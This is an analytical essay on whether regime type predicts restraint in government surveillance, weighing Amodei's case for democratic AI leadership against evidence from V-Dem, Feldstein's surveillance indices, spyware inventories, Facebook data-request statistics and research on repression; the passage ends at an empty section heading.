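# Does Regime Type Predict Restraint with Powerful Surveillance Technology?

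## What does it mean to say that democracies would show restraint?

Government surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements and associations by police, intelligence agencies and other arms of the state. In its older form, an officer who has reason to suspect a particular person of spying or smuggling, for example, takes the evidence to a judge and asks for a warrant, which is an order permitting that one search. In bulk collection, an agency gathers the data of a great many people without suspecting each of them, stores it, and decides later whom to look up. Often this is metadata, meaning data about a communication (who called whom, when, for how long) without its content. Metadata can still reveal a lot. If someone calls a cancer clinic every week for a year and then a hospice, the call records alone suggest that the caller or someone close to them is dying of cancer.

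Warrants are poorly suited to bulk collection because there is no particular search for a judge to assess when the data is gathered. Restraint then depends more on oversight, meaning review of an agency's conduct by someone outside its chain of command, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an independent commissioner with a right to see the files. Review by the agency's own lawyers, however conscientious, does not count as oversight.

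Lawyers and historians of intelligence have long asked how well these checks have worked. The question now also bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people hold that it matters a great deal who builds the most advanced AI first, partly because they believe a democracy would not turn it on its own citizens.

### The claim and its doubters

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, makes a detailed case for democratic leadership in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Powerful AI would remove this check. It could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He ranks the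 Chinese Communist Party first among the actors to worry about, and sees no way to counter autocracies in the age of AI except to arm democracies with it.

Democracies that are competitive in AI come second on that list, though. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence services from acting against their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, and Amodei adds that some are already eroding. So he would arm democracies "carefully and within limits". He rules out mass surveillance of a country's own population, which he calls "entirely illegitimate". He also doubts that American law forbids all of it, since the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many conversations in the past, but AI could transcribe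 them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties legislation to prevent this, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants to stop agencies from buying the data that Americans share with private companies and analysing it in bulk. He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would have to adopt safeguards of this kind. His view that a democratic lead is safer therefore depends on limits holding, and some of those limits do not exist yet. But the later essay also claims, with little qualification, that modern democracies have "largely managed this balance successfully" between the state's power and its citizens' liberty, a claim that can be tested against history.

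The claim that democracies would show restraint has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a democracy would not use powerful surveillance against its own people, and one clear counterexample refutes it. The weak version is that a democracy would do less harm than an autocracy with the same tools, or would stop sooner. No single scandal can refute the weak version, which makes it more plausible but also much harder to check.

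Some of the doubts concern Amodei and Anthropic's interests. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends "healthy skepticism" because Amodei has a large financial stake in the outcome. The Decoder reported that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and to its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants. These interests don't make Amodei's argument false, but the Palantir criticism also bears on whether democracies show restraint, since it concerns what a democracy is already doing to people inside its borders.

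Other doubts concern the substance. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that discusses Amodei's warnings, argues the thesis in its title. Democracies can be nationalist too, so if the thesis is right, a democratic lead may not be safer for the world. This is less of an objection to the narrower idea that such a lead is safer for the leader's own citizens, because a state can bully its neighbours without interfering with its own newspapers. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security, questions the race framing itself, arguing that the more important contests are within societies and that a handful of American companies profit whoever wins them.

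Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) raises a different worry, that AI could harm democracy itself, and ranks this among the technology's most important risks. An OpenAI employee wrote it in a personal capacity during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the ranking is right, the premise of the race argument is weaker than it looks, because a country that is democratic when it takes the lead may not stay democratic.

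### What counts as a democracy

Any test must sort countries in a way that does not depend on the tester's sympathies. The most convenient classification comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses V-Dem data to divide states into four classes, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count of states in each.

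| Regime type | In plain words | Number at end of 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free elections, plus courts, a legislature and rights that constrain the government | 31 | Germany, Norway, Spain |
| Electoral democracy | Free elections, weaker constraints | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Greece, Poland |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free and fair, or too little freedom around them | 57 | Hungary, India, Mexico |
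| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the top office | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |

To count as a democracy, a country must score above 2 on a 0-to-4 scale for having real multiparty elections, above 2 on a second 0-to-4 scale for holding them freely and fairly, and above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 index that combines 41 indicators, including freedom of expression and of association. A country that misses any of these thresholds is an autocracy, and is then classified only by whether it holds multiparty elections on paper for its chief executive and legislature. A democracy counts as liberal if it also scores above 3 out of 4 on access to justice (separately for men and for women) and on transparent, predictable law enforcement, and above 0.8 on an index that averages individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive and legislative constraints on the executive.

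Lührmann and colleagues admit that the cut-offs on the two indices are arbitrary. V-Dem deals with this in part by marking countries whose margin of error crosses a cut-off. It marks the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada as electoral democracies that might belong one class higher.

Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in a single year, while the electoral parts of its score held steady. Other trackers also show a decline. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, collects several for the Pew Research Center, and Schmitz (2026), in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, describes an index from the intergovernmental body International IDEA that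 puts the country at its lowest point in fifty years of measurement. So if the United States wins the race in something like its present state, it will have working elections but weakening checks, and the practical question will be whether restraint comes from the elections or from the checks.

These classes are partly defined by the restraint they are being used to predict. A state qualifies as a liberal democracy because its courts and legislature constrain the executive and its citizens enjoy individual liberties. If liberal democracies spy on their critics less, some of that will be true by definition. Mauritius illustrates the problem. According to Nord and colleagues, its government censored the media and harassed journalists, its wiretapping came to light, and by 2023 the country had become an electoral autocracy. Voters changed the government in 2024, and a year later Mauritius counted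 as a democracy again. The wiretapping could be classed either as something an autocracy did or as part of how a democracy stopped being one.

The American past raises the same difficulty. An early version of the V-Dem rules classified the United States before the civil rights gains of 1968 as a liberal democracy, and Lührmann and colleagues added criteria because that and a few similar results looked wrong to them. The change is sensible, but it also makes it easy to exclude the older American abuses from the record of liberal democracy. Excluding them is a poor defence of the race argument, because people who favour a democratic lead mean actual countries, with whatever institutions those countries have at the time.

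### Acquiring, using, abusing, correcting

Arguments about surveillance and democracy go wrong most often by treating four outcomes as one: acquisition, use, abuse and correction. Suppose an interior ministry buys a system that matches faces from street cameras against the national identity register. It has acquired a tool, but nothing has happened to anyone yet. If the police run the system under a judge's order to find a murder suspect, they use it. Running it on the crowd at an opposition rally to get a list of names is abuse, which means surveillance that breaks the law or targets people for their politics, journalism, religion or ethnicity. If a newspaper then reports the abuse, the government may correct it by ending the practice, destroying the list and changing the rules so that the next minister cannot repeat it. It may instead set up an inquiry and wait for public interest to fade.

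Here, a state shows restraint if it does not use an available surveillance power against its own population, or uses it only within limits that an independent body enforces. A state can therefore use surveillance cameras and still show restraint, so a long list of democracies that own facial recognition is little evidence for or against democratic restraint.

A government can also fail to show restraint without committing abuse. Recording all public conversations, as in the earlier example, would not be abuse as defined above if it broke no law and the authorities had not yet used the transcripts to identify dissenters. But if no outside body set limits on the recording, there would be no restraint either. This distinction matters more as the technology improves, because the drafters of a law can only forbid what they think is possible.

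Correction probably deserves the most weight of the four. Amodei fears that AI in the hands of autocrats would lead to repression that citizens would find extremely difficult to reform or overthrow. A democracy that abused its tools and then reliably stopped would still differ from such a regime in the way that matters, and much more than one that apologised and then passed a statute allowing the same abuse. Exposure is different from correction, though both involve headlines and hearings, because a practice can continue through years of publicity.

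### Why the record is hard to read

Surveillance is secret, and how much the public learns about it depends on how open the country is. Suppose a democracy commits 10 abuses in a decade and its journalists and courts uncover 5, while an autocracy commits 100, of which 2 come to light. Judged by known abuses, the democracy looks worse, even though it committed a tenth as many. The share of abuses exposed rises with a free press and an opposition that has reason to investigate, which are also what separate democracies from autocracies. Comparing the two by their known abuses therefore requires an independent estimate of the share exposed in each.

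Within a single country, too, the number of known scandals can depend on the strength of oversight. A new oversight committee with real powers may expose more scandals in its first two years than the country had seen in the previous twenty, and a committee that has lost its powers may expose none. A decade without scandals could therefore mean that there was little abuse or that the abuse was well hidden.

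Relying on expert ratings instead of scandals doesn't solve the problem, because experts can only mark a country down for abuses they know about. A democracy that hides its abuses well presumably keeps its high score. This error makes democracies look better, while the error in counting scandals makes them look worse, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Some evidence depends less on a government's candour. Technicians can find traces of spyware on a victim's phone regardless of what the government says, and a leaked customer list includes buyers of every regime type. Old government files are more detailed, but the governments that open them are mostly democracies. Researchers can also study correction directly by taking abuses that everyone now accepts as fact and asking what ended each one. Nearly all of these cases come from countries open enough to have left a record,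 so this method is much better at showing which checks worked inside democracies than at showing how democracies compare with China.

Differences in wealth also make restraint hard to measure. Rich states buy more technology of every kind, and many of the richest states are democracies. A list of governments that own a surveillance system therefore partly reflects which governments can afford one, and it makes democracies look keener on surveillance than they are. A poor dictatorship may likewise look restrained when it only lacks the money and trained staff for such a system. Researchers can begin to link ownership to regime type only when they compare states of similar means.

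## Do democracies acquire and use surveillance technology less than autocracies?

Democracies do not, on the whole, acquire or use surveillance technology less than autocracies. They are at least as likely to have AI-assisted cameras and policing software, and they seem to ask Facebook for user data more often. Phone spyware is a partial exception because a smaller share of democracies than autocracies is known to have bought it, although liberal democracies barely differ from closed autocracies. These findings come from counts of which governments own a tool or have requested data, so they are reasonable evidence about acquisition, patchy evidence about use and poor evidence about abuse.

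### Cameras, face matching and policing software

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was one of the first global counts of AI surveillance. Feldstein searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public material on 176 countries. He looked for facial recognition, "smart city" platforms (networks of cameras and sensors that report to a control centre) and "smart policing" (software that analyses data to guide investigations or predict crime). At least 75 countries had one or more of these. The share was 51% among liberal democracies, 41% among electoral democracies, 41% among electoral autocracies and 37% among closed autocracies.

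Feldstein used V-Dem's names for the regime classes but not its method of sorting countries into them. According to the notes to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, he averaged each country's scores from Freedom House, the Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem, then applied his own cut-offs. He classed a country as a liberal democracy if its average was 8 or more out of 10. His percentages therefore do not correspond exactly to V-Dem's classes.

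A more serious limit is that the index records only whether surveillance technology is present in a country, so one city's purchase can be enough to count. The French port of Marseille planned a network of about a thousand "intelligent" cameras, and Baltimore's police used facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combined biometric surveillance with social media monitoring to control a whole region. The index counts France, the United States and China the same. Feldstein did not score the scale of surveillance because so little information was available that any scoring would have reflected the researcher's own leanings. He also did not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones.

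Secrecy probably lowers the figure for autocracies. Feldstein left out several countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, where he found signs of AI surveillance that he could not verify. Wealth probably raises the figure for democracies. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had the technology, which he attributed mostly to technological underdevelopment, while 40 of the world's 50 biggest military spenders had it. The percentages are not adjusted for secrecy or wealth, so the 14-point gap between liberal democracies and closed autocracies is weak evidence that democracies are keener on surveillance, though it is better evidence that they do not abstain from it.

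Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which replaces the 2019 figures, lists 97 of 179 countries as having AI surveillance technology, 78 of them with facial recognition in public places. Some of the growth comes from a wider definition, which now includes software that monitors social media. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, reported that 52 of the 97 were democracies by V-Dem's classification for 2021. That year V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies, so 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies had the technology. Democracies were also ahead in the 2019 figures, but the size of the lead can't be compared directly because the 2019 index used different cut-offs to classify countries.

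A government may also own a system that doesn't work. Feldstein reported that after the government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore, Pakistan, crime across the province stayed flat or rose in the following years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". Some of the 97 governments may have systems that provide little actual surveillance, but they are counted the same as governments that can follow a person across a city.

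### Phone spyware

Spyware secretly takes over a phone and lets its operator read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone. Digital forensics tools copy the contents of a phone that the police have seized. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) counted 74 governments that had obtained spyware or digital forensics tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocratic and 30 democratic, and the paper concluded that autocracies are "much likelier" to buy.

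The two totals alone can't support that conclusion, because they depend on how many regimes of each type exist. If there had been 132 autocracies and 90 democracies, for example, the same totals would mean that one in three of each had bought. *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues, 2022) counts 90 autocracies and 89 democracies in 2021, so the 44 autocracies known to have bought were 49% of all autocracies, and the 30 democracies were 34% of all democracies. An autocracy was about one and a half times as likely as a democracy to be a known buyer, so "likelier" is right but "much" somewhat overstates the difference.

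Feldstein and Kot also label each buyer with one of V-Dem's four classes, which allows the same sum for each class.

| Regime type | Countries in 2021 | Known buyers, 2011–2023 | Share that bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Electoral democracy | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| Electoral autocracy | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| Closed autocracy | 30 | 13 | 43% |

Liberal democracies and closed autocracies, the two classes that the race argument contrasts most sharply, buy surveillance technology at almost the same rate. One more buyer among the 34 liberal democracies would give them the higher rate. Most of the overall gap between democracies and autocracies comes from the two middle classes, with electoral autocracies the most likely to buy and electoral democracies the least. One possible reason is that electoral autocrats have legal opposition parties to monitor and elections they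 could lose, but the inventory can't be used to test this.

These percentages could shift because some buyers are certainly missing. Feldstein and Kot cite a finding by Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, that at least 14 EU member states had acquired Pegasus, the best-known product, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Their country list links only seven EU members to NSO. Some of the other seven may already be on the list as customers of different firms. If none of them is, the number of democratic buyers rises from 30 to 37, the share of democracies that are buyers rises to 42%, and about half the gap with autocracies disappears. Unknown autocratic buyers would widen the gap, and there may well be more of them, since fewer people in autocracies are free to investigate.

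The evidence came from wherever investigators happened to find it. *Global Inventory of Commercial Spyware & Digital Forensics* (2023) draws on major newspapers and research groups such as Citizen Lab and Privacy International. Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, appears often in the dataset, partly because a 2015 breach exposed 400 gigabytes of its files, including customer invoices. Most of its competitors had no comparable leak. Trade records, which Beraja and colleagues used to study exports of facial recognition, depend less on chance disclosures.

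Each country also has one regime label for the whole period, though some changed regime type during it. Feldstein and Kot classify El Salvador and Nigeria as electoral autocracies, but Boese and colleagues say they became autocracies in 2021. Anything either government bought while it was still a democracy is therefore counted as an autocracy's purchase. Armenia changed from an autocracy to a democracy in the same year, so the errors do not all go in one direction.

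The largest omission is spyware that governments build themselves. Feldstein and Kot left out operations such as those of America's National Security Agency, Israel's Unit 8200 and their Chinese and Russian equivalents because so little is known about them. Britain and France are both absent from the list, but that is not good evidence that they don't hack phones. Wealth therefore distorts the two Carnegie counts in opposite ways. It makes democracies look more inclined to use cameras, but it also lets the richer ones write their own spyware, which keeps some of them off a list of customers.

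The list also counts each country as one buyer whether it acquired spyware, forensics tools or both, which obscures large differences between countries. The United States is on the list largely because of forensics. Feldstein and Kot report that more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought equipment for extracting data from phones, and that they use it in cases as minor as shoplifting and graffiti. Djibouti is on the list because the CIA bought Pegasus spyware for it.

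More recent totals suggest the market is still growing. SC Media reported in 2023 that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, more than 80 countries had acquired commercial spyware over the previous decade. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) put the agency's latest figure at around 100. Neither report divides the buyers by regime type. But if more than half of the world's governments own commercial spyware, ownership is a weak indicator of regime type.

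### Asking Facebook for data

A government that asks a company for a person's data is trying to surveil that person, so these requests are more direct evidence of use than purchases are. Meta, which owns Facebook, publishes the number of requests it receives from each country. *Stalker states* (Panao, 2025, in the journal *Democratization*) used these figures for 176 countries from 2013 to 2023 and found that democracies were more likely to request user data than authoritarian or hybrid regimes. Panao argues that such requests let governments get around legal protections against surveillance, and that a significant portion of them are emergency requests, made without a warrant. *Compared to authoritarian governments, democracies request user data from Facebook* (2026), a summary from Panao's university, the University of the Philippines, offers the explanation that voters expect democratic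 governments to respond quickly to threats, and that this pressure leads officials to skip safeguards.

The finding may well be right about requests, but it is a poor measure of how much governments want their citizens' data, because governments don't all depend on Facebook to the same degree. Suppose police in Germany and police in China both want to know whom an activist has been writing to. The German police send Meta a request, Meta's staff review it and may refuse, and Germany's published total rises by one. China blocks Facebook, so the activist uses a Chinese app whose operator can hardly refuse the police. China's total does not change, though its police have probably learned more with less trouble.

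An autocracy that doesn't block Facebook may also ask Meta for user data less often because it expects Meta to refuse or has other ways to get information. Feldstein and Kot's country notes report, for example, that Bahrain used forensics tools in prosecuting dissidents and that Myanmar ordered telephone companies to install interception software, neither of which is counted in Meta's figures.

The American count presumably includes some foreign investigations. When foreign police ask for data through a legal assistance treaty with the United States, the company receives the request as an American warrant or court order. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* explains that the company cannot identify how many requests arrive this way. Regime type alone also doesn't easily explain the ranking of countries. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), India made more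 requests than any other country in the first half of 2025, ahead of the United States with 81,064. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, although it counted India as a democracy for much of the period that Panao studied. Raw totals also reflect population, and India has many Facebook users.

Emergency requests were too small a share of government requests in 2025 to be the main way in which democracies obtain data from Facebook. They are meant for cases such as a kidnapping, where someone could die while police wait for a judge. Meta reports that they made up 6% of American requests in the first half of 2025. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, puts the worldwide number at about 46,000 out of 374,516, or roughly one in eight. That is still a lot of requests without a court order, and some of them may be pretexts.

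A high number of requests can be a sign of restraint. A government is more constrained when it must ask a company that can refuse, and that publishes the number of requests twice a year, than when it intercepts data directly from cables. But Meta also reports that 77.3% of the American requests came with orders forbidding it to tell the user, and people cannot challenge a search they don't know about. A fairer test than the raw count would compare requests per Facebook user, and the share Meta refused, among countries that don't block the site. It would still not show how much of the use was abuse.

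### Internet control during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic is useful for comparing regimes because it gave governments of every type a reason to tighten control of the internet at the same time. Kneuer, Schünemann and Bahms (2024), in *Internet Control and Disinformation Across Regime Types*, tracked several forms of control from 2006 to 2023. They used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index to sort countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and autocracies, and took most of their measures of control from V-Dem's expert ratings. They also counted government requests to Twitter to remove posts.

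Full democracies increased their legal regulation of online content more than any other group during the pandemic, then returned to their earlier level. Autocracies showed no such rise during the pandemic but tightened regulation later. Removal requests to Twitter from democratic governments had been rising sharply since 2018, and the pandemic reinforced the trend. Autocracies were the main users of social media shutdowns. Full democracies moved slightly toward using them during the pandemic but reversed in 2023, and flawed democracies made a similar move toward them after 2021. Oddly, full democracies were the only group whose governments spread more disinformation after the pandemic than during it.

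Kneuer and colleagues take this as evidence that democracies are becoming more like autocracies. They show more clearly that democracies tightened their controls than that they came to resemble autocracies. A country can step up its controls for a year and still be far from an autocracy's level, and the gap in shutdowns between the groups stayed wide. The researchers acknowledge that some of the removal requests were probably attempts to stop false claims about masks and vaccines. Their links between regime type and control also became statistically stronger when they switched to V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which is unsurprising because that index includes freedom of expression.

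More recent figures suggest that internet freedom is still declining in free countries. *Freedom on the Net* is an annual survey of 72 countries by the advocacy group Freedom House. In the 2025 edition, half of the countries rated "free" declined over the year and only two improved, according to Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine.

This evidence concerns censorship, which controls what people may say and read online, whereas surveillance concerns what the government knows about them. A state can do either without the other. The pandemic study is mainly useful here as a check on the Facebook result, because it shows autocracies relying more on shutting platforms down while democracies send requests to the companies that run them. Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Society Survey Codebook*, describe a closer measure of surveillance, a dataset in which country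 experts rate how governments monitor social media, separately from censorship and shutdowns. They warn against relying on scores from three or fewer experts, which are most common for small countries. Monitoring is also harder for experts to see than a shutdown, which everyone in the country notices.

### From ownership to abuse

Feldstein wrote in 2019 that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments are more prone to abuse AI surveillance than liberal democracies, and that the quality of a country's governance matters most. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from his index, because it does not link any surveillance system to a harm. They need other evidence about how governments behave.

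The spyware inventory offers some evidence about use, because Feldstein and Kot attach a short note to each buyer about what it did. In a rough count of those notes, journalists, activists, politicians, protesters or religious minorities appear as actual or reported targets for 4 of the 14 liberal democracies (Botswana, Greece, Israel and Spain), 9 of the 16 electoral democracies and about half of the 44 autocracies. Among buyers, electoral democracies seem to have targeted such people about as often as autocracies did, and liberal democracies less often.

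A note of a line or two is weak evidence, and a blank one may only mean that nobody investigated. The count also gives the same weight to a police force that went after one reporter's sources as to a state that hacked dissidents for years. Spyware use is probably easier to expose in democracies, which would make electoral democracies look worse compared with autocracies than they are. That can't easily explain why liberal democracies, where exposure should be easiest, come out best. With only 14 liberal democracies, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, elections alone do little to stop governments from putting spyware on their critics' phones, and the courts, legislatures and legal protections that set liberal democracies apart may do much more.

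## Do democracies abuse it less, and which features of democracy matter?

Full democracies torture, jail and kill their own people much less than other states do. The evidence on whether they also abuse surveillance less is thinner, but most of it suggests they do. In both cases the benefit seems to come only after a country has real competition between parties and real limits on its executive. It can also shrink quickly when the country faces violent conflict or elects a leader hostile to those limits.

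### The domestic democratic peace

Political scientists use the term "domestic democratic peace" for the idea that democracies repress their own people less than other regimes do. The name comes from the "democratic peace", the better-known idea that democracies rarely fight each other. The usual explanation is that democratic leaders have more to lose from repression and less to gain. Voters can remove a government that mistreats them, and courts and legislatures can block its orders. A leader who loses an election can hope to win a later one, so holding on to power by force is less tempting.

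Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007) studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. It found that democracy reduced repression, but that it reduced torture, killing and similar violence more than it reduced restrictions on civil liberties.

An earlier study of the same countries and years, *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* (2004), examined whether democracy ends repression or only makes it milder. Davenport sorted each country's record in each year into one of nine groups by its level of killing (little, some or much) and restrictions (few, some or many). He measured democracy on a seven-step scale of how far institutions limit the executive. With each step up the scale, the odds were about four times as high that a country would be in the mildest group rather than the group with little killing and some restrictions.

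Countries that were still becoming more democratic did not share this benefit. A country was less likely to be in the mildest group while limits on its executive were growing. Established institutions seem to restrain governments, but new ones may take years to do so.

*Democracy and State Repression*, a dissertation that Davenport supervised, argues that most results in this literature come from comparing different countries, because few countries changed enough to be compared with their own past. Norway represses its people less than Belarus does, but the two also differ in wealth, history and much else, and statistical controls can only partly account for these differences. The research is therefore a better guide to how existing democracies behave than to what would happen if a given country became more or less democratic.

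### Where the effect begins

Using statistical methods that do not assume a straight-line relationship, Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, found that more democracy made no difference to human rights violations until a country reached a certain level of democracy. Above that level, violations fell roughly in step with democracy. A flawed democracy may therefore not be noticeably safer than an autocracy.

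*Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), by Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, found that human rights records reliably improved only at or near the top of the Polity scale, which scores how democratic countries are from −10 to 10. The study compared each country's institutions in one year with its human rights record five years later. Many researchers call a country democratic once it scores 6, but countries that had passed that mark did not have clearly better records.

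The two studies differ on whether restraint grows steadily once it starts, but in both, the first steps towards democracy do little to increase it. If that is right, many states that V-Dem classes as electoral democracies may get only a small part of the benefit. This fits the notes in Feldstein and Kot's spyware inventory, where the electoral democracies listed targeted critics about as often as the autocracies did.

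### Competition and constraint

Davenport divides the features of democracy that might matter into "voice", meaning participation and competition in elections, and "veto", meaning institutions that can block the executive. In *Trumping the Domestic Democratic Peace*, a short essay about his earlier findings, he reports that voice reduced repression more. Armstrong and Davenport's *Peace by Piece* compared the components of democracy across 144 countries. It also found that political competition was the best single predictor of low repression, ahead of limits on the executive, though no single institution did much by itself.

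Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify multiparty competition as the most important feature. They found that elections could be associated with a worse human rights record where parties could not compete freely or the executive had few limits. They argue that competition helps because a government gains little by crushing a rival who may soon be able to retaliate. A party that expects to lose power within a few years has good reason not to leave its successor a police force used to harassing the opposition.

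These results are easy to overstate because the measure of competition partly overlaps with repression. Polity rates how freely people can pursue alternatives to the government's policies, so a government that jails the opposition will not score well. The five-year gap in *Thinking Inside the Box* reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since governments that repress in one year tend to do so in later years. Voice and veto are also hard to separate among the most democratic countries. States with the top score for both competition and executive constraints nearly always had the top score for everything else.

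### When conflict takes over

Civil war can affect repression more than democracy does, even when democracy's effect is large. In Davenport's 2004 estimates, each step up the scale of executive constraints cut a country's relative chance of being in the worst group, with much killing and many restrictions, by about half. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would cut that chance about 45-fold, but a civil war multiplied it by about 100, more than cancelling the benefit. These figures are rough, but the difference is large enough to matter.

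Riots and guerrilla warfare are less extreme forms of conflict, but Davenport reports that they also weakened the restraining effect of every democratic feature he studied. *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*, which is mainly about torture, argues that democratic institutions lose their power to prevent abuse when governments face dissent. One reason it gives is that citizens who feel threatened are less willing to hold their government to account. It cites early survey research in which Americans were more accepting of torture when the victim had an Arabic name.

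Davenport thinks democracy protects people only as long as voters and leaders see them as fellow citizens. A politician who persuades voters that a group is made up of outsiders or rebels may win votes by promising to repress it. This weakness is serious for surveillance because voters may accept monitoring of foreigners, migrants or extremists, and the agency doing the monitoring often decides in secret who belongs in those groups.

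### Why surveillance may be different

None of this research measured surveillance directly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues took their human rights scores from the Political Terror Scale, which grades countries from 1 (best) to 5. In countries graded 1, the state does not imprison people for their views, torture is rare and political murder is extremely rare. The descriptions of the five grades do not mention surveillance, so a government that read everyone's letters but imprisoned nobody for their contents could get a 1.

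Secrecy also weakens elections, the main mechanism that is supposed to restrain democracies. A killing leaves a body and a grieving family, and a torture victim who survives can testify. But the target of a wiretap usually never finds out, and voters cannot punish a government for something they don't know it did. Electoral competition should therefore do less to prevent secret surveillance than to prevent police violence, while courts and committees that can demand to see the files should matter more. If so, veto may matter more than voice for surveillance, the opposite of Davenport's ranking for violence. The spyware inventory supports this, but it is far too small to settle the matter.

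Surveillance can also take the place of violence. A government that would lose office for jailing an opposition leader may still be able to read her messages. Davenport's finding that democracy reduces killing more than it reduces restrictions suggests that democracies sometimes settle for milder methods. But surveillance is often used to prepare for violence, since secret police have to know whom to arrest. A government that holds no political prisoners has less use for lists of dissidents. So the domestic democratic peace probably extends to surveillance, but in a weaker form.

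### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Trade data provide more direct evidence about surveillance. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. They started from the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, then searched company websites and news reports for more. They compared "mature democracies", defined as countries that score at least 7 on Polity, with all other countries, which they called "autocracies and weak democracies".

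Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each to import surveillance AI, against 8.5 for the other countries. But mature democracies tend to be richer, and they import more advanced technology in general. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment, controlling for the size of each economy and the distance between trading partners. An autocracy or weak democracy was about 4 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy the other products from any given exporter, but only about half a percentage point less likely to buy surveillance AI.

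The study's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" means that they import more of it relative to their other high-tech purchases. They are about as likely to buy it as mature democracies of similar economic size.

Autocracies and democracies differ more in who supplies their surveillance AI than in how much they buy. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable mature democracy, but regime type made almost no difference to its other advanced exports. American surveillance exports showed no such bias.

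The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized variation), the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. There was no such rise in the years just before or after. Unrest had no similar effect on their imports of other advanced technology or American surveillance AI, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI during their own unrest. Governments that bought the technology in years of unrest probably wanted to use it on protesters.

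It is less clear that unrest causes the purchases. The absence of an earlier rise is evidence that it does, but yearly data cannot show whether the protests or the contract came first within a year. The unrest measure also draws on news reports of many kinds of conflict, including arrests of activists, so a ruler who decides to crack down could produce both the "unrest" and the purchase. The estimates are of borderline statistical significance.

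The evidence that the cameras themselves damage democracy is weaker. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control, and they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. Two of their other results support this view. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern during unrest, and purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in election quality. If the decline accompanies purchases from either country, the buyer's intentions probably matter more than the political system of the country that sells the cameras.

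The technology may still help rulers stay in power. Among autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-average amount during unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. This difference is suggestive, but it amounts to four countries and could easily be due to chance.

Mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no consistent decline in their elections. This supports the race argument, but less than it seems to, because the measure covers electoral conditions such as whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased and whether voting is peaceful. If a legislature stopped supervising the intelligence agencies while elections stayed fair, the measure would show no decline.

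### Illiberal leaders

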